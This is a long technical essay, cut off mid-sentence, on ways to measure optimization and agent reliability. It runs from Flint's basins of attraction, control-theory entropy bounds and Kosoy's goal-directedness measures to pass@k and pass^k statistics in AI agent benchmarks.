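The watering system's 95% success rate could have several explanations. A valve might stick at random in one run out of twenty. The system might always fail with trays that arrive bone-dry, as one in twenty does. Or it might always work in nineteen greenhouses and never in the twentieth, where the water is too salty. The first failure comes from chance within a run, the second from the starting state, and the third from the environment, meaning the rules by which one state leads to the next.

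The achieved distribution q, averaged over all trays in all greenhouses, is the same in each case, so any measure calculated from p and q gives the same score, even though the predictions differ.

| Cause of the failures | An identical second attempt at a failed tray succeeds | Ten trays in a row succeed in a greenhouse picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking valve | 95% | 60% |
| Bone-dry trays | 0% | 60% |
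| Salty greenhouse | 0% | 95% |

### A small target and a wide basin

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how a system behaves from different starting states. An optimizing system tends to move from any point in a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved, which for a house under construction means the builders, the bricks, the blueprint and the food supply. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

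Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess x, calculates the slope of (x² − 2)², moves x a small step downhill, and repeats. If someone overwrites x in the middle of a run, the next steps bring it back toward √2 and the program gives the same final answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if one of their variables were overwritten this way.

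Not every starting value works, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. With the essay's step size of 0.001, starting values from just above 0 to about 15.8 lead to √2. A start at −1 leads to −√2, a start at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero, and starts above about 22.4 overshoot further with every step.

If the description of a state includes everything that affects what happens next, a single disturbance puts the system in a new starting state, and the system recovers if that state is still in the basin. Repeated disturbances can prevent recovery. If vandals remove walls faster than the builders can replace them, the builders never finish the house, even though they could repair any one night's damage.

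Flint's definition accounts for how well a system handles disturbances, which a bit score can miss. Suppose a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and a robot is there to make sure it does. If p describes the valley without the robot, the ball's default probability of reaching the bottom is near 1, so the robot scores almost 0 bits. But if someone puts a barrier in the ball's way, the robot can lift the ball over it, which gravity can't do. Flint therefore counts the valley with the robot as a stronger optimizing system. A bit score would show the difference only in runs with a barrier, and only if p also allowed for the barrier.

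The definition also excludes some results that could get a high bit score. Any exact arrangement of billiard balls at rest is very improbable under a uniform p, so it would score many bits for someone who preferred it. But moving one ball while the others are still rolling changes where they come to rest, so the table isn't an optimizing system.

The definition also doesn't need a default distribution, which helps when no separate optimizer exists. A tree, for example, tends to grow to full size, and can do so even after someone cuts it off at the base. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, so it is unclear what one would remove to get the world without the optimizer.

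However, the definition doesn't provide a number. Flint suggests measuring robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be, but gives no way to weigh one kind against another. The robot makes the valley more robust to barriers, but changing a few bits in the robot's memory could disable it or make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

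One could count configurations and take log₂ of the basin's size divided by the target set's size. This brings back the problem of the number printer, because a program that sets a variable to zero would score more bits if the variable had more digits. *Defining optimization* raises the related difficulty that most attempted definitions count any system that settles into an attractor, however simple, while most people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

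The phrase "tends to" also doesn't specify how often a system must reach the target, or by when. Flint notes that any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, and suggests adding a time limit T.

### What one bit about the starting state is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, do provide a number for how much a controller can narrow a range of starting states. They measure the range by its entropy, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely states and 0 bits for a known state. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the state, while a closed-loop controller uses a sensor. For a closed-loop controller, they prove that

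entropy removed ≤ D + I(X; C)

D is the most entropy that a single fixed action can remove from any distribution of starting states. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the starting state X and the controller's action C, or the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

Suppose the eight states X0 to X7 form a ring, and the only possible actions shift the system a fixed number of places around it. A shift moves probabilities from state to state but never merges two states into one, so it removes no entropy, and D = 0.

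A controller that has no sensor and always shifts the state by three moves X4 to X7, the best state, and scores 3 bits. Across the eight possible starting states, it ends once in each state, so the uncertainty about the final state is still 3 bits. The controller is deterministic, but it is a lucky selector because its score depended on starting at X4.

With a one-bit sensor, the controller can detect whether the system is in the lower half (X0 to X3) or the upper half (X4 to X7). It shifts the system by four if it is in the lower half and otherwise does nothing. Every run now ends in the upper half, with X4 to X7 equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. The controller has removed one bit of entropy, exactly as much as the sensor provided. With a second bit, the controller could always bring the system to X6 or X7, and with a third, always to X7.

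The proof treats the closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers, one for each action it might choose. In the example, each sensor reading leaves four possible states, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and the controller then shifts them all by the same amount. By the definition of D, a fixed action can remove at most D bits, so someone who knows the reading still has at least 2 − D bits of uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know the reading is, on average, at least as uncertain. Since D = 0 in the example, the final entropy is at least 2 bits.

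This example reaches the limit because both readings lead to the same four final states. If the controller read the sensor but never shifted, each reading would still leave four states, but a different four, so the total uncertainty would stay at 3 bits.

Entropy measures how spread out the results are, not how good they are. A controller that always moved the system to the lower half would also remove 1 bit. In this example, though, the sensor limits success in much the same way. A single shift moves at most k of the eight equally likely starting states into a target of k states. The sensor has two possible readings, so the controller can use two shifts and at most double the chance of hitting any fixed target, a target gain of 1 bit. The controller above achieves this doubling for three targets. Its chance of ending in the upper half rises from 1/2 to 1, in the top two states from 1/4 to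 1/2, and in X7 from 1/8 to 1/4.

The limit also depends on which actions are available. If the controller had a reset button that sent every state to X7, D would be 3 bits even without a sensor. Friction similarly brings balls from many starting points in the valley to rest in the same place. So a system that reliably ends in a few states from many starts either has information about where it started or acts on a world where different states can lead to the same one.

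In the bound, D is the most uncertainty a blind controller can remove from any distribution of starting states. On a particular distribution, a controller that sees the state can therefore outperform a blind one by more bits than it observes. Suppose the controller acts by naming a state. If the name is right, the system moves to X7, and if it is wrong, the system moves at random to one of the other seven states. The system starts in X0, X1, X2 or X3 with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A controller that sees the state always reaches X7, while a blind one raises the uncertainty to at least 2.8 bits. The difference is at least 2.8 bits, though the first controller used only 2 bits of information. The bound still holds because no starting distribution lets a blind controller reduce the uncertainty. At best, when the starting state is certain, it can name that state and keep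 the uncertainty at zero. D is therefore 0, and feedback can remove up to 2 bits.

### Scoring a system across environments

Touchette and Lloyd keep the rules fixed while the starting state varies. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a measure that also covers changes in the rules:

universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

V(μ) is the total reward the system can expect in environment μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum includes every environment that a program can simulate. Because V is an expected value, it already averages over chance within a run, and different starting states can count as different environments. The result is a single number that covers all three sources of variation.

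Simple environments dominate the sum. An environment with a complexity of 5 bits has a weight of 1/32, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Earning 5% of the possible reward in the first therefore adds more to the sum than earning all of the reward in the second.

The weights also determine how much memorizing a combination helps. Each of the lock's 2^20 combinations gives a separate environment. Most combinations have no pattern, so describing one takes about 20 bits on top of the description of the lock. Someone who knows just one such combination gains only about a millionth of the weight that a lock with no secret would have. A combination of all zeros has a much shorter description, so always trying zeros is a better policy than guessing at random.

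Legg and Hutter want an intelligence test to be repeatable, so that the same individual gets about the same score each time. The outcome score isn't repeatable for the guesser at the lock. Legg and Hutter also want an absolute scale, because IQ compares a person with a population, which wouldn't work for machines whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and keep changing.

Universal intelligence is less absolute than this suggests, because K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, depends on the programming language. If a change of language makes one environment's shortest program 10 bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. Universal intelligence therefore replaces the choice of a default distribution over outcomes with a choice of weights over environments.

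Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, since no program can find K for every environment. Shane Legg and Joel Veness later devised a way to estimate it, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The method generates random programs in a simple language, lets the system interact with each one for a limited number of steps, and averages the rewards. Short programs are more likely to come up, so the average doesn't need separate weights. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 programs has a standard error of at most 0.005. But the sample will rarely include any particular complex environment, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the system would do there.

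In the comments under *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic wrote that Yudkowsky's measure seemed to have little practical use and that AIQ was much more reasonable. The critic eventually agreed with Armstrong that the complaint about exhaustive search largely failed, but also objected that Yudkowsky's measure applies to one problem at a time, while the name "optimisation power" suggests a more general ability. Another commenter recommended a measure like universal intelligence, but pointed out that it can't be computed and requires a prior over environments.

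The critic is right about generality, because we can't infer anything about the next problem from a 20-bit result on one problem unless we know how the two are related. But AIQ isn't the better measure for every purpose. The watering system would presumably do badly in nearly all randomly generated programs, yet it is very good at looking after seedlings. We need something like AIQ to choose a system for unknown tasks, but to find out how much a system changed one greenhouse, we need a measure with a baseline for that greenhouse.

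The two measures also differ in where the goal comes from. Legg and Hutter's environments set the goal through rewards, because a tester can't assume that a machine or an animal will understand instructions. Legg and Hutter admit that this mixes up solving a task with finding out what the task is. Yudkowsky's measure uses the system's own preference ordering, which an observer first has to work out. One commenter suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score, but noted that every system might then appear to have the goal that the laws of physics hold, and to achieve it perfectly.

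That goal would score close to zero under a sensible default distribution, as the stone on the ground does. *Defining optimization* also discusses a goal chosen afterwards to match exactly what happened, which would score very high, as the 30 coin tosses do.

### Average or worst case

The proposed repair to the lottery objection was to use either the worst result over a set of starting states or the expected result. These two measures can favour different systems. An example is the controller with the one-bit sensor and a second controller that sees the state exactly and moves the system to X7, but jams whenever the system starts in X0. The eight starting states are equally likely, and the average treats the state numbers as utilities.

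| | One-bit sensor | Jams in X0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average final state | 5.5 | 6.125 |
| Worst final state | X4 | X0 |
| Runs that end in X4 or better | 100% | 87.5% |
| Runs that end in X7 | 25% | 87.5% |

If the starts other than X0 are equally likely, the controller that jams has the higher average only when X0 occurs in less than about 24% of runs. Above that, the one-bit controller has the higher average. Anyone using the average therefore needs to know how often each start occurs. The worst case can be found without those frequencies, but a single hopeless start determines it.

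A compromise is to ask what level a system reaches from most starts. The highest level reached or exceeded from at least seven of the eight starts is X7 for the controller that jams and X4 for the one-bit controller. Flint's definition gives a similar result. It requires success from every point in the basin, which is a worst-case standard, but the observer can leave out a start from which the system fails. The controller that jams then counts as an optimizing system with a basin of seven states and a target of one, a ratio of 2.8 bits. The one-bit controller goes from eight states to four, a ratio of 1 bit. These ratios alone don't show that X0 is outside the first controller's basin.

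Universal intelligence is an average, so rare failures barely lower it. A system that earns nothing in an environment with a complexity of 20 bits loses at most about a millionth of a point. This is a sensible way to measure general ability, but people in that environment couldn't rely on a high score as evidence that the system would work there.

### Reaching a peak or holding a level

A single run can also vary over time, so measuring it requires choosing which moments count. Bagiński, in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, considers scoring the state at a time T, but finds no natural way to choose T when the process has no fixed end. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the previous one would rule out agents that accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

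In a footnote, Bagiński notes that scoring a high quantile of the states in a period, such as the maximum, favours an agent that tries to hit a peak once, while a low quantile favours one that keeps what it has achieved from degrading. Suppose that, within a single run, one system behaves like a lucky selector, spending nine steps out of ten in X0 and one in X7, while another behaves like a weak controller, staying in X4 throughout. The first has the better maximum (X7 against X4), but the second has the better median and minimum (X4 against X0 for both).

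The minimum over a period can never be better than the starting state, so a system that climbs from X0 to X7 and stays there has the same minimum as one that never moves. Using the 20th percentile instead gives the system time to climb, because somewhat less than a fifth of the period can be poor without affecting the score.

The maximum rises with the length of the period even if nothing is optimizing. If each step moves to one of the eight states at random, with equal probability, the chance of visiting X7 at least once is 74% in ten steps and 98% in thirty. A high maximum over a long period therefore needs the same correction as a winner's score when the winner is picked from many entrants. The median of such a random process stays near the middle of the ordering however long it runs.

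In a comment Bagiński quotes, Altair holds that only the later state matters, so he would not combine moments. He reasons that anything valuable about the earlier states, such as an agent's memory of them, would still be part of the later one. This works when the result is something that lasts, like a finished house. If the goal is to keep a room warm all winter, the temperature on the last day is a poor measure of success, unless the description of the final state includes people's memories of being cold.

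## Can the improbability of a policy replace the improbability of an outcome?

Sticking valves, salty greenhouses and cold weeks in midwinter all lower the expected utility of a watering system's policy, as long as the utility function covers the whole winter and somebody has assigned probabilities to the greenhouses. Expected utility therefore already accounts for failures, but it has no natural scale. Yudkowsky's 2008 method for scoring plans supplies one when applied to policies:

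policy score(π) = −log₂ P(a policy drawn at random has at least the expected utility of π)

Here π is the policy. Drawing a policy at random requires a probability measure over policies, which serves the same purpose as the default distribution over outcomes.

A policy of guessing at a lock with 2^20 settings has an expected success of 2^−20, so a lucky guess can't raise the policy's score.

The choice of policies for the comparison still matters. Suppose the lock's combination never changes, and the draw covers only policies that each try one fixed setting every time. Only one of them ever opens the lock. Random guessing opens it once in a million tries, which beats all the others, so guessing scores 20 bits, the same as knowing the combination. The problem goes away if the draw often produces policies that guess at random, or if the measure uses the size of the expected utility and not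 just its rank.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses the size in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*. He compares a system to a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the available options. The system's score is −log₂ q, where q is the fraction at which the quantilizer does as well as the system. (Hubinger asks for the smallest such q, but smaller fractions do at least as well, so he must mean the largest.) Random guessing at the lock matches q = 1 and scores 0 bits. A system that opens the lock half the time matches a quantilizer that picks between the right setting and one wrong one, so it scores 19 bits. A system that always opens the lock scores 20. For a single target like this, the score equals the target gain.

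The quantilizer also improves on expected bits in the example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Always producing the middle outcome scores 0.36 bits and doing nothing scores 0. The coin toss between the best and worst outcomes is worse than doing nothing and also scores 0.

### Kosoy's definition, term by term

Hubinger suggests a base distribution that favours simple policies. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, had already built a measure on that idea, which she calls goal-directed intelligence:

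g(π) = the highest value, over all priors ζ and utility functions U, of C(simplest policy at least as good as π) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) − C(U)

The prior ζ gives probabilities for how the environment will respond to each action. The utility function U adds up rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is "at least as good" as π if its expected utility, calculated using ζ and U, is at least that of π.

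C measures complexity as the length of a program plus the weighted logarithms of the time and memory it needs. Kosoy uses logarithms so that searching through n bits' worth of possibilities adds about as much complexity as storing n bits. For example, suppose the lock's combination is the only number below 2^20 that satisfies a certain equation. A policy can store the number, which takes 20 bits, or test all 2^20 candidates, which adds 20 bits if each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

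Subtracting C(U) keeps contrived goals from earning a high score. Every policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards doing exactly what that policy does. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, Armstrong and Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that nobody can work out a system's goals from its behaviour alone. But describing the contrived function takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so subtracting C(U) leaves almost nothing. A high score requires a goal that is short to state and hard to achieve, such as winning at chess.

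The term D(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference prior ζ₀ that gives simple environments more weight, is meant to do the same for contrived priors. Kosoy says that nobody can cheat by writing the policy into the prior, but in this form the term doesn't seem to prevent it. For example, a policy could store an arbitrary 1,000-bit combination, and ζ could give half its weight to ζ₀ and half to a world where that combination opens a lock. The divergence would be at most 1 bit, because it is large only when ζ nearly rules out something that ζ₀ allows. Any policy that does as well must contain the combination, so this policy scores about 1,000 bits minus the penalty for the goal.

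*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* closes this gap by replacing both subtractions with K(U, M), the length of the shortest program that describes both the utility function U and a universal machine M, a computer that can run any program. The prior then favours environments with short programs on M. To make the world with the 1,000-bit combination likely, someone has to describe a machine with the combination built in, which adds about 1,000 bits to K(U, M) and cancels the gain.

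This version, which Kosoy calls ADAM (Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure), also replaces C with program length alone. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* bounds the score of any computable policy by the length of its shortest program, up to a constant, since the policy is always at least as good as itself. Kosoy reads the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

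### The policy as the outcome

Kosoy remarks that with the goal and the prior held fixed, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with the policy as the "outcome" and 2^−C as the measure over outcomes. The two subtracted terms are then constant, so the measure varies only with the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well. If each policy has weight 2^−C, a 20-bit policy has the same weight as one particular setting of the lock. When only one short program does well enough, the total weight of the good policies is close to 2^−C, so minus its logarithm is close to C.

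The two calculations differ slightly when several programs qualify. If exactly two 20-bit programs open the lock, their combined weight is 2^−19, so Yudkowsky's formula gives 19 bits and the shortest-program rule gives 20. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the combined-weight version as a variant and leaves open whether it always agrees with ADAM up to a constant. Kosoy slightly prefers the shortest-program version because she can prove more about it.

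In the post, Hubinger recommends correcting for the length of the goal when comparing systems with different goals. Suppose two copies of the same algorithm each contain a description of their goal, one 10 bits long and the other 1,000 bits. Without the correction, the second could score up to 990 bits higher, although its algorithm is no better.

### A stored combination and a written clue

Three policies for the lock show how the score behaves. The first guesses at random, and the second always dials a stored combination. The third reads a note beside the lock and dials the combination written on it, or guesses if there is no note. Suppose that storing the combination takes 20 bits more than guessing, and reading a note takes 10 bits more. The goal and the prior are the same throughout the table, which includes only these extra bits.

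| Situation | Guessing | Stored combination | Reading the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combination every time, no note | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Same combination every time, correct note | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| New combination every time, correct note | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the first row, the policy's stored combination opens the lock every time, and any policy that does as well must contain that combination. In the last row, the same policy succeeds once in a million tries, no better than guessing, so its 20 bits describe how well it fits one particular lock.

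In the middle row, the stored combination still opens the lock every time, but its score falls to 10 bits because someone put up a note that lets a shorter policy succeed just as often, even though the stored-combination policy never reads it. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes a similar effect for code lengths: if the environment already supplies the structure, the remaining specification can be very short even if the object itself contains a lot of information.

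Only the policy that reads the note works in both situations with a note, yet it never scores more than 10 bits. The full definition reduces the scores further. Building the stored combination into the prior takes 20 bits, which cancels that combination's score, and describing the goal of opening locks may well take more than the 10 bits scored for reading a note.

Scoring policies also doesn't remove luck entirely. Suppose an engineer picks a combination by tossing 20 coins and builds a machine that always dials it. About one such machine in a million opens the lock every time and, with the prior fixed, scores 20 bits. The luck is now in the machine's design instead of in each run. This is a smaller problem, since the machine will open the lock again, but the score doesn't measure the engineer's skill. Kosoy conjectures that, under ADAM, the average score of randomly generated policies can't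 exceed the complexity of the process that generates them by more than a constant.

### Reliable and simple

Suppose the watering system's whole policy is to water each tray when the soil is dry, and that this rule takes 30 bits to specify. Its score on this measure can't exceed 30 bits however many trays it saves, whereas its outcome score grows with use. But the measure also gives a useful system a low score because a short program can do the job.

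The score isn't a smooth function of reliability either. If the 30-bit rule saves 95% of trays and handling the salty greenhouse takes another 400 bits, a policy that saves every tray could score 430. If a single extra instruction could handle the salt, the same improvement would add only a few bits. The score depends on how hard it is to program a policy with a given success rate, so the success rate can't be inferred from the score alone.

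A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that this also affects very strong optimizers when only program length counts. A general search procedure can be short, and a few more symbols can make it search for an enormous number of steps. Such a program might pursue its goal extremely well and still score low. Kosoy agreed that this is an important point and said that she regards the version that ignores computation as a toy model. A realistic version would take computation into account, as her first definition did. That would raise the search procedure's score but not the watering rule's, because the rule is quick as well as short.

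Adding the logarithm of running time to a policy's complexity may not be enough to stop very long policies from counting as simple. A commenter under Hubinger's post imagined someone in a very simple universe who writes a policy down in a prominent place. A short program can simulate that universe and copy out the policy, so the policy counts as simple even if it fills trillions of pages. If the simulation takes 2^400 steps and each doubling of running time adds one bit, the running time adds only 400 bits, while a trillion pages of text hold more than a million billion bits.

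### Which language, and whose goal?

Like universal intelligence, the policy score depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for the lock's combination would reduce the 20 bits to one or two. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) states the standard limit on this effect, which is that changing the reference machine changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, the same for every string. In ADAM, too, the choice of reference machine changes a score only by a constant. That constant can be the length of a program that translates one language into another, perhaps thousands of bits. This hardly matters for a policy that scores ten million bits, but it can be much larger than the scores of the lock and the watering rule.

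Kosoy sees this as an advantage over universal intelligence. With some languages, even the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence keeps repeating one action because it expects any other to lead to permanent disaster. ADAM avoids this problem only because it searches over priors. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that if the prior is fixed, as in the simple policy score, the result depends on which machine defines that prior.

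Searching over utility functions means that an observer doesn't have to choose the goal, but the search may find several goals that fit about equally well. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, up to changes of scale within small regions of possible histories. A commenter showed that the conjecture was false as stated, because if the agent never takes a certain action, one can change the utility of everything that follows it without affecting the agent's behaviour. Kosoy expects other versions to hold for strongly agentic policies, but not for everything, since there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

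*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) is more sceptical. It treats agent descriptions of a system as optional, holds that a system generally has many of them, and questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and other researchers let the observer state the goal. Their measure is how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues that goal, and it doesn't use program length.

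*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) averages over many goals instead. One of its measures compares two ways of getting a policy. The first is to choose a reward function at random and solve for a near-optimal policy, and the second is to choose a policy at random. The measure divides the probability of getting the policy the first way by the probability of getting it the second way. This is a likelihood ratio, so its base-2 logarithm is the evidence in bits that the policy pursues some goal.

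A single choice among the lock's settings gives no such evidence. If every setting is equally likely to earn the most reward, every policy that always dials one setting is equally likely to be optimal, and the ratio is 1. Longer sequences of choices are more informative. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, found an optimal policy for half of them, and assigned random policies to the rest. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed put in some state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less often. The experiment shows that researchers can estimate the ratio in small worlds where they know how each policy arose, but it doesn't identify which goal a particular policy has.

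### Goals that help with almost any goal

*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a 2025 post, calls an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any final goal. For example, an effective paperclip maker and an effective staple maker would both gather energy. This avoids having to choose a final goal for the measure. A measure based on making staples would rate an agent that wants only paperclips as stupid. The words "tends to" make this a measure of policies, because an agent with a good strategy keeps its rating when it fails through bad luck.

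The proposal doesn't solve the problem with the watering system, because a device that only keeps seedlings healthy gathers hardly any resources, however reliable it is. The post notes that very impatient agents would also rate as unintelligent, because they neglect long-term investments such as amassing energy. It presents the definition as rough and possibly flawed.

One commenter objected that instrumental goals belong to games with many turns, where an agent can use its earlier gains, while intelligence should apply to any game. On this view, the link between intelligence and instrumental goals should be a theorem rather than a definition. The post's author replied that the important cases have many turns. One could measure accuracy on a single question, but that would rate a system that deliberately gives wrong answers as unintelligent. The objection seems right about definitions, but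 it matters less if the aim is only to rank agents that act over long periods.

Another commenter preferred to measure how wide a range of goals an agent can reach. The author asked whether a paperclip maker can reach a state with few paperclips when it would never try to. The commenter answered that a goal counts if rewarding the agent for it in training would produce a policy that reliably achieves it. This measures the policies an agent could learn, whereas the policy score measures the one it has now.

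A third suggestion in the comments uses information theory. It adds the information that an agent's internal state gives about its next observation to the information that its action gives about the next state of the world, then subtracts penalties for memory use and for observations the agent fails to predict. The second term does not measure control in the usual sense. If a controller with a three-bit sensor moves the system on the ring of eight states to X7 from every starting point, the next state never varies, so the action gives no information about it and the term is 0 bits. If the system instead starts in a known state and the controller shifts it by a random number of places, the action determines the next state and the term is 3 bits.

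## Do tests of AI systems report one success or a success rate?

Developers and evaluators of AI systems rarely calculate bits. They give a system a set of tasks, decide what counts as success, run the system on each task once or several times, and report a percentage. That percentage may describe whether the system can succeed at all or how often it does. If the system succeeds with probability r on each try, and the tries are independent, the chances over k tries are

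chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − r)^k

chance of success every time = r^k

A system with a 30% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 6 in a million chance of succeeding all ten times.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | practically 100% | 11% |
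| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

A system needs a 26% success rate for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but a 99.5% success rate for the same chance of succeeding all ten times. A lucky selector can therefore do well on the one-success measure, and a weak controller does well on both measures if the target is modest.

### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k measures how often all k succeed. Researchers first used pass@k for systems that write code, because unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) can pick a working version out of the k attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. It uses this measure because it simulates customer service for a shop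 and an airline, where a customer whose request goes wrong isn't helped if another attempt would have succeeded.

Evaluators have to estimate both chances from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, *τ-bench* estimates the chance of success every time as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

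The estimated chance of at least one success is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Both estimates are correct on average, but either can be far off in a single test.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 45 possible groups of eight runs, 1 contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. In repeated 10-run tests, such an agent would get an estimate of 0% in 32% of tests, 2.2% in 30%, 20% in 27% and 100% in 11%, and the average estimate would be 17%.

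The obvious alternative is the "plug-in" estimate, which raises the observed success rate to the power k. It gives 17% here, but it tends to be too high. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but the plug-in estimate from 20 runs averages 26%, because lucky tests raise the estimate more than unlucky tests lower it.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that if a task has no observed successes, its estimated chance of at least one success in k runs is zero, however large k is, even though the true success rate may be above zero. For example, a system with a 10% success rate fails five times in a row 59% of the time.

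*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many evaluations give only an average success rate, often from a single run, and seldom state the number of runs. With one run per task, nobody can distinguish a system that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves each task half the time.

### Two rankings of the same models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on every one of 507 tasks from business workflows. The table compares four of the models.

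| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | Success in all 20 runs (plug-in estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.81% | 11.75% |

Of the four models, Kimi-K3 is the best at succeeding once, while GPT-5.6 Sol is the best at succeeding every time. Qwen3.8-27B ranks second at succeeding once but last at succeeding every time. Across the whole test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has the highest every-time score, 47.53%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is second at 46.89%, although its average success rate (58.31%) is only the fifth highest.

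The every-time scores are probably too high because they are plug-in estimates. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, which is 8.7% of the total, not 11.75%.

The definition of success can also change a ranking. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each attempt and counts it as a pass above a threshold of 0.75. When models are ranked by success in all three attempts, raising the threshold to 0.80 reverses the order of about 3 or 4% of model pairs, and raising it to 0.90 reverses about 13%. Target gain has the same weakness.

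Some measures of reliability don't require success, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent in its outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides consistency into getting the same outcome on repeated attempts, taking similar steps, and using similar amounts of time and money. Similar steps make an agent easier to audit, and predictable use of time and money makes budgeting easier.

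*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis tasks, with three attempts at each. In one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in at least one attempt on 54% and in all three on 31%, a gap of 23 percentage points. In another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero because the model never succeeded. A small gap between the two measures is therefore a good sign only if the scores are high.

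### When tries are not independent

Both formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success, regardless of the results of the other runs. The results for GPT-5.2 don't fit this assumption. Its average success rate is 46.28%. If that were its chance on every run of every task, it would succeed in all 20 runs on about 2 tasks in 10 million, and at least once on practically every task. Instead it succeeded in all 20 runs on 8.7% of the tasks and never on 15%.

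The main reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, a system always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven. Its average success rate, at-least-once score and every-time score are then all 30%, however many tries it gets. For ten tries, the formulas would have used that 30% average to predict an at-least-once score of 97% and an every-time score of 6 in a million.

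*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves a general version of this for tries that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the instructions. If r is the average success rate over all conditions, the chance that all k tries succeed is at least r^k, because the average of kth powers is never smaller than the kth power of the average. By the same reasoning, the chance that at least one try succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − r)^k. The paper recommends checking how far the observed rate of all k tries succeeding exceeds r^k before treating repeated runs as independent.

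In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the research organization Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems (12.5%) in each run. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one. If the runs were independent and the model had a 12.5% chance of solving every problem, it would be expected to solve 1.6% of the problems in both runs and 23% in at least one. It actually solved 8% in both and 17% in at least one. The two runs used different software around the model, so they are not exact repeats, but this is the pattern produced when some problems are harder for the model than others.

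*CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research, found the same pattern earlier. An agent using GPT-4o solved 22.22% of the hardest tasks on average and 8.89% in all three tries. If every task had the same 22.22% chance of success on each independent try, the agent would solve about 1.1% in all three.

An attempt can also change the conditions for the next one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the usual estimates require earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged. If an agent books the wrong flight with a customer's money, its second attempt starts from a worse position. Failures can help later attempts too. Ten random guesses at a lock with ten settings open it 65% of the time, but someone who remembers which settings have failed always opens it within ten attempts.

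### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, relates success rates to the difficulty of tasks. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a system has a given chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators run a system six times on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that is equivalent to

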